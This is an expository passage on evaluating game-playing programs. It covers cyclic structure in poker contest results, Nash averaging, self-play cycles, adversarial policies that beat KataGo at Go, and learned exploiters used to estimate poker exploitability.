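Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, introduced a way to measure how much of a table like this a single ranking can explain. They adapted it from earlier mathematical work on ranking. Each result Aᵢⱼ becomes the difference between two ratings plus a remainder:

Aᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + Cᵢⱼ, where rᵢ = (1/n) Σ Aᵢⱼ, summed over j

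A program's rating is its row total divided by the number of programs, n. With four programs, the divisor is four instead of the three used for the contest average, because the row includes the program's zero result against itself. The remainder, C, is the cyclic part. Each of its rows adds up to zero, so no program gains from it overall.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the split to the odds of winning a game, but *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) notes that it also applies to average winnings. For 2006, the ratings are 0.295 for Hyperborean, 0.072 for BluffBot, −0.021 for Monash BPP and −0.346 for Teddy.

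| Match | Result | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean against BluffBot | +0.05 | +0.22 | −0.17 |
| Hyperborean against Monash BPP | +0.72 | +0.32 | +0.41 |
| Hyperborean against Teddy | +0.41 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| BluffBot against Monash BPP | +0.53 | +0.09 | +0.44 |
| BluffBot against Teddy | −0.19 | +0.42 | −0.61 |
| Monash BPP against Teddy | +1.17 | +0.33 | +0.84 |

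The ratings predict that BluffBot beats Teddy by 0.42, but BluffBot lost by 0.19. They predict the right winner in the other five matches, though often with the wrong margin. Measured by the sum of squares, the ratings account for 36% of the variation in the table and the cyclic part accounts for 64%.

Total bankroll ranks programs in the same order as these ratings, so it reflects none of the cyclic part. That part can matter even near the top of a field. In 2017, PokerBot5 came second on bankroll despite losing heavily to the four programs that placed above it in the runoff.

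Elo, the rating system used in chess, has the same limitation. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The ratings predicted all three winners when each program was given two extra numbers to describe its part in the cycle.

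Ratings also depend on who enters. If rock, paper and scissors each enter a contest once, they all average zero. If scissors enters twice, rock has the highest average, though it plays no better than before. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging, which uses a game where two players each pick a program and receive its result against the other's. The equilibrium of that game gives every program a weight, and a program's score is its average result against the programs under those weights. Extra copies share one program's weight, so they don't change the scores.

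Hyperborean beat every other program in 2006, so Nash averaging would give it all the weight and rank the others only by their results against it. Teddy would move above Monash BPP, since it lost 0.41 to Hyperborean and Monash BPP lost 0.72. But Nash averaging uses only the results in the table, so it cannot detect a weakness that no entrant exploited, and it would not have revealed Hyperborean's in 2006.

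### Training by self-play and measuring by self-play

Developers can use self-play to compute a strategy or to check whether a program is improving. In two-player zero-sum games, if both players use CFR, their average strategies are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Even in those games, though, self-play results are not guaranteed to show whether a program is improving.

In rock-paper-scissors, a program can beat its previous version every time without becoming less exploitable. Suppose the first version always plays rock, and each new version plays the best response to the last. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version wins every round against its predecessor, but the fourth is identical to the first, and all of them are as exploitable as a strategy can be. The average of the first three versions, however, plays each move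 a third of the time, which is the equilibrium.

The latest version can therefore win repeatedly without being any better. The training may still be working, provided the program finally plays the average. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar cycle in practice, among saved versions of a program that learned Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, by self-play.

Most contest entrants ran CFR on an abstraction, so its guarantee did not extend to hold'em itself.

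### Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Many of the strongest Go programs learned by self-play, and they play far better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

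KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. During training, it learns to imitate the results of KataGo's own search and to predict the winners of games KataGo plays against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in a similar way, but its opponent was a fixed copy of KataGo and it learned only from its own moves. The attacker could also run KataGo's network on any position to get the network's suggested moves. The researchers began with weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

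The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. With 0.13% as much training as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the added rule, where "search" is the number of search steps KataGo took per move.

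| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search steps. At 10 million steps, each move would take more than an hour on a good home computer. Extra search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

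The attacker beat KataGo but lost even to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. This is a cycle like the one in 2006, but far more extreme. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's method from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that cycles become rarer among the strongest players, as a spinning top narrows towards its tip. Wang and colleagues presented their result as evidence against relying on this. The two findings may be compatible, because the attacker was weak by ordinary standards. Matches among strong programs could show few cycles, and their ratings could look consistent, even if a specialist outside that group beat one of them almost every time.

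KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. Soon afterwards, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, which used only 32 steps of search. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own special training, with more than twice as much of it as before. For the second, they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo against it, repeating this for nine rounds. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. New attackers often beat all three.

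| Defence | Attack | Search by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
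| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. With 65,536 steps of search, the December 2023 network lost 27% of games to the ring attack, according to FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board*. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 steps. But at 512 steps the same attacker won 81%, and it needed less than 5% of the defended program's training computation to do so.

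Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Over their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A program could therefore beat every attacker it had played and still lose to the next one. The vision transformer also lost, so the older type of network could not be the only cause. The researchers suspected self-play, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

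This evidence does not carry over to poker directly. Go has no hidden information, and KataGo plays its latest network instead of an average strategy, so the guarantee behind CFR does not apply to it. In both games, though, programs improved steadily against one another while an unusual opponent could still beat them heavily.

### Learning a best response

Calculating an exact best response is impossible in Go and no-limit hold'em, and local best response depends on rules of thumb specific to poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) presents a more general method that trains an exploiter for each program.

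Once Bob's strategy is fixed, Alice has an ordinary one-player problem, because he is effectively part of the rules of the game. Like local best response, her program tracks the exact probability of each hand he could hold. It draws one of those hands at random and simulates the play ahead, taking Bob's actions from his strategy. A neural network estimates the position's value where the simulation stops. After many simulations, Alice chooses an action, and the results of her games train the network. Her winnings are a lower bound on Bob's exploitability, as in any other match.

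The researchers first tested the method where they knew the right answer. In heads-up limit hold'em, it found 90% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, compared with 65% for local best response. In seven small games, they trained exploiters against strategies from ten iterations of CFR+, and the exploiters found between 95% and almost 100% of the exploitability.

The results in no-limit were weaker. Timbers and colleagues tested a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, using data files that its creator provided. Their exploiter won 1,259 mb/h. Local best response had won up to 4,020 mb/h from the original, but no more than 763 when it was free to bet in every round. The learned exploiter won more than local best response did without hand-tuning, but less than a third of the most that local best response had won.

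A test in Go showed that match results and exploitability can rank programs differently. The researchers trained two programs that differed only in how they learned to evaluate positions. The first won 23% of games against the second, but a learned exploiter won about 20% of games against the first and 40% against the second. The program that lost the match therefore appeared to be less exploitable.

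That conclusion is uncertain because both figures are lower bounds. A low score can mean that a program is hard to exploit or that the exploiter has not learned how. When the researchers trained an exploiter in stages, against opponents that searched progressively deeper, its win rate rose to around 90%, so the earlier figures evidently reflected the exploiter's training as well as the programs' weaknesses.

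The method also takes a lot of computation. Each experiment used roughly 128 of Google's specialised AI processors to play games and four more to train the network, and every new program needs its own exploiter. The method works best with full access to the program's strategy, although an approximate copy can still give a valid lower bound. It also requires a game, such as poker, with few enough hidden possibilities for a computer to track them all.

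### The case for comparing programs with one another

A match is much cheaper than any of these worst-case tests, and rivals can play one without revealing their strategies to each other.

For the largest games, researchers still have few alternatives to matches. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability calculations for five large games and used them to compare learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates exploitability in games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc hold'em, but relies on matches for larger ones. *BluffJAX* (2026) measures exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but uses a fixed, previously trained opponent for heads-up hold'em. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing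 Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward "brittle agents" that exploit one opponent's flaws but remain vulnerable themselves.

Match results often tracked real improvement in poker. Apart from the 2009 entry, Alberta's contest programs from 2007 to 2011 became less exploitable as their results against Cepheus improved. In Alberta's 2013 study, the abstractions that did best in matches were also the least exploitable under CFR-BR.

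Exploitability can also miss differences between strategies. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared a player who always folds with a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+. The two had almost identical exploitability, at 1.00 and 1.01, but the exploiter had much more difficulty learning to beat the CFR+ strategy. That strategy would be the better choice against ordinary opponents, as a match against almost any competent player would show. In games with three or more players, an equilibrium strategy can lose, so results against a varied field may be a more useful measure than exploitability.

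How much a comparison can reveal depends largely on the opponents. Playing a new program against ten of its ancestors may test the same few skills ten times, while one unrelated opponent can expose a weakness that the new program and its ancestors all share. The most demanding opponent of this kind is an exploiter trained against the new program, and its result can be reported in the same table as the others.
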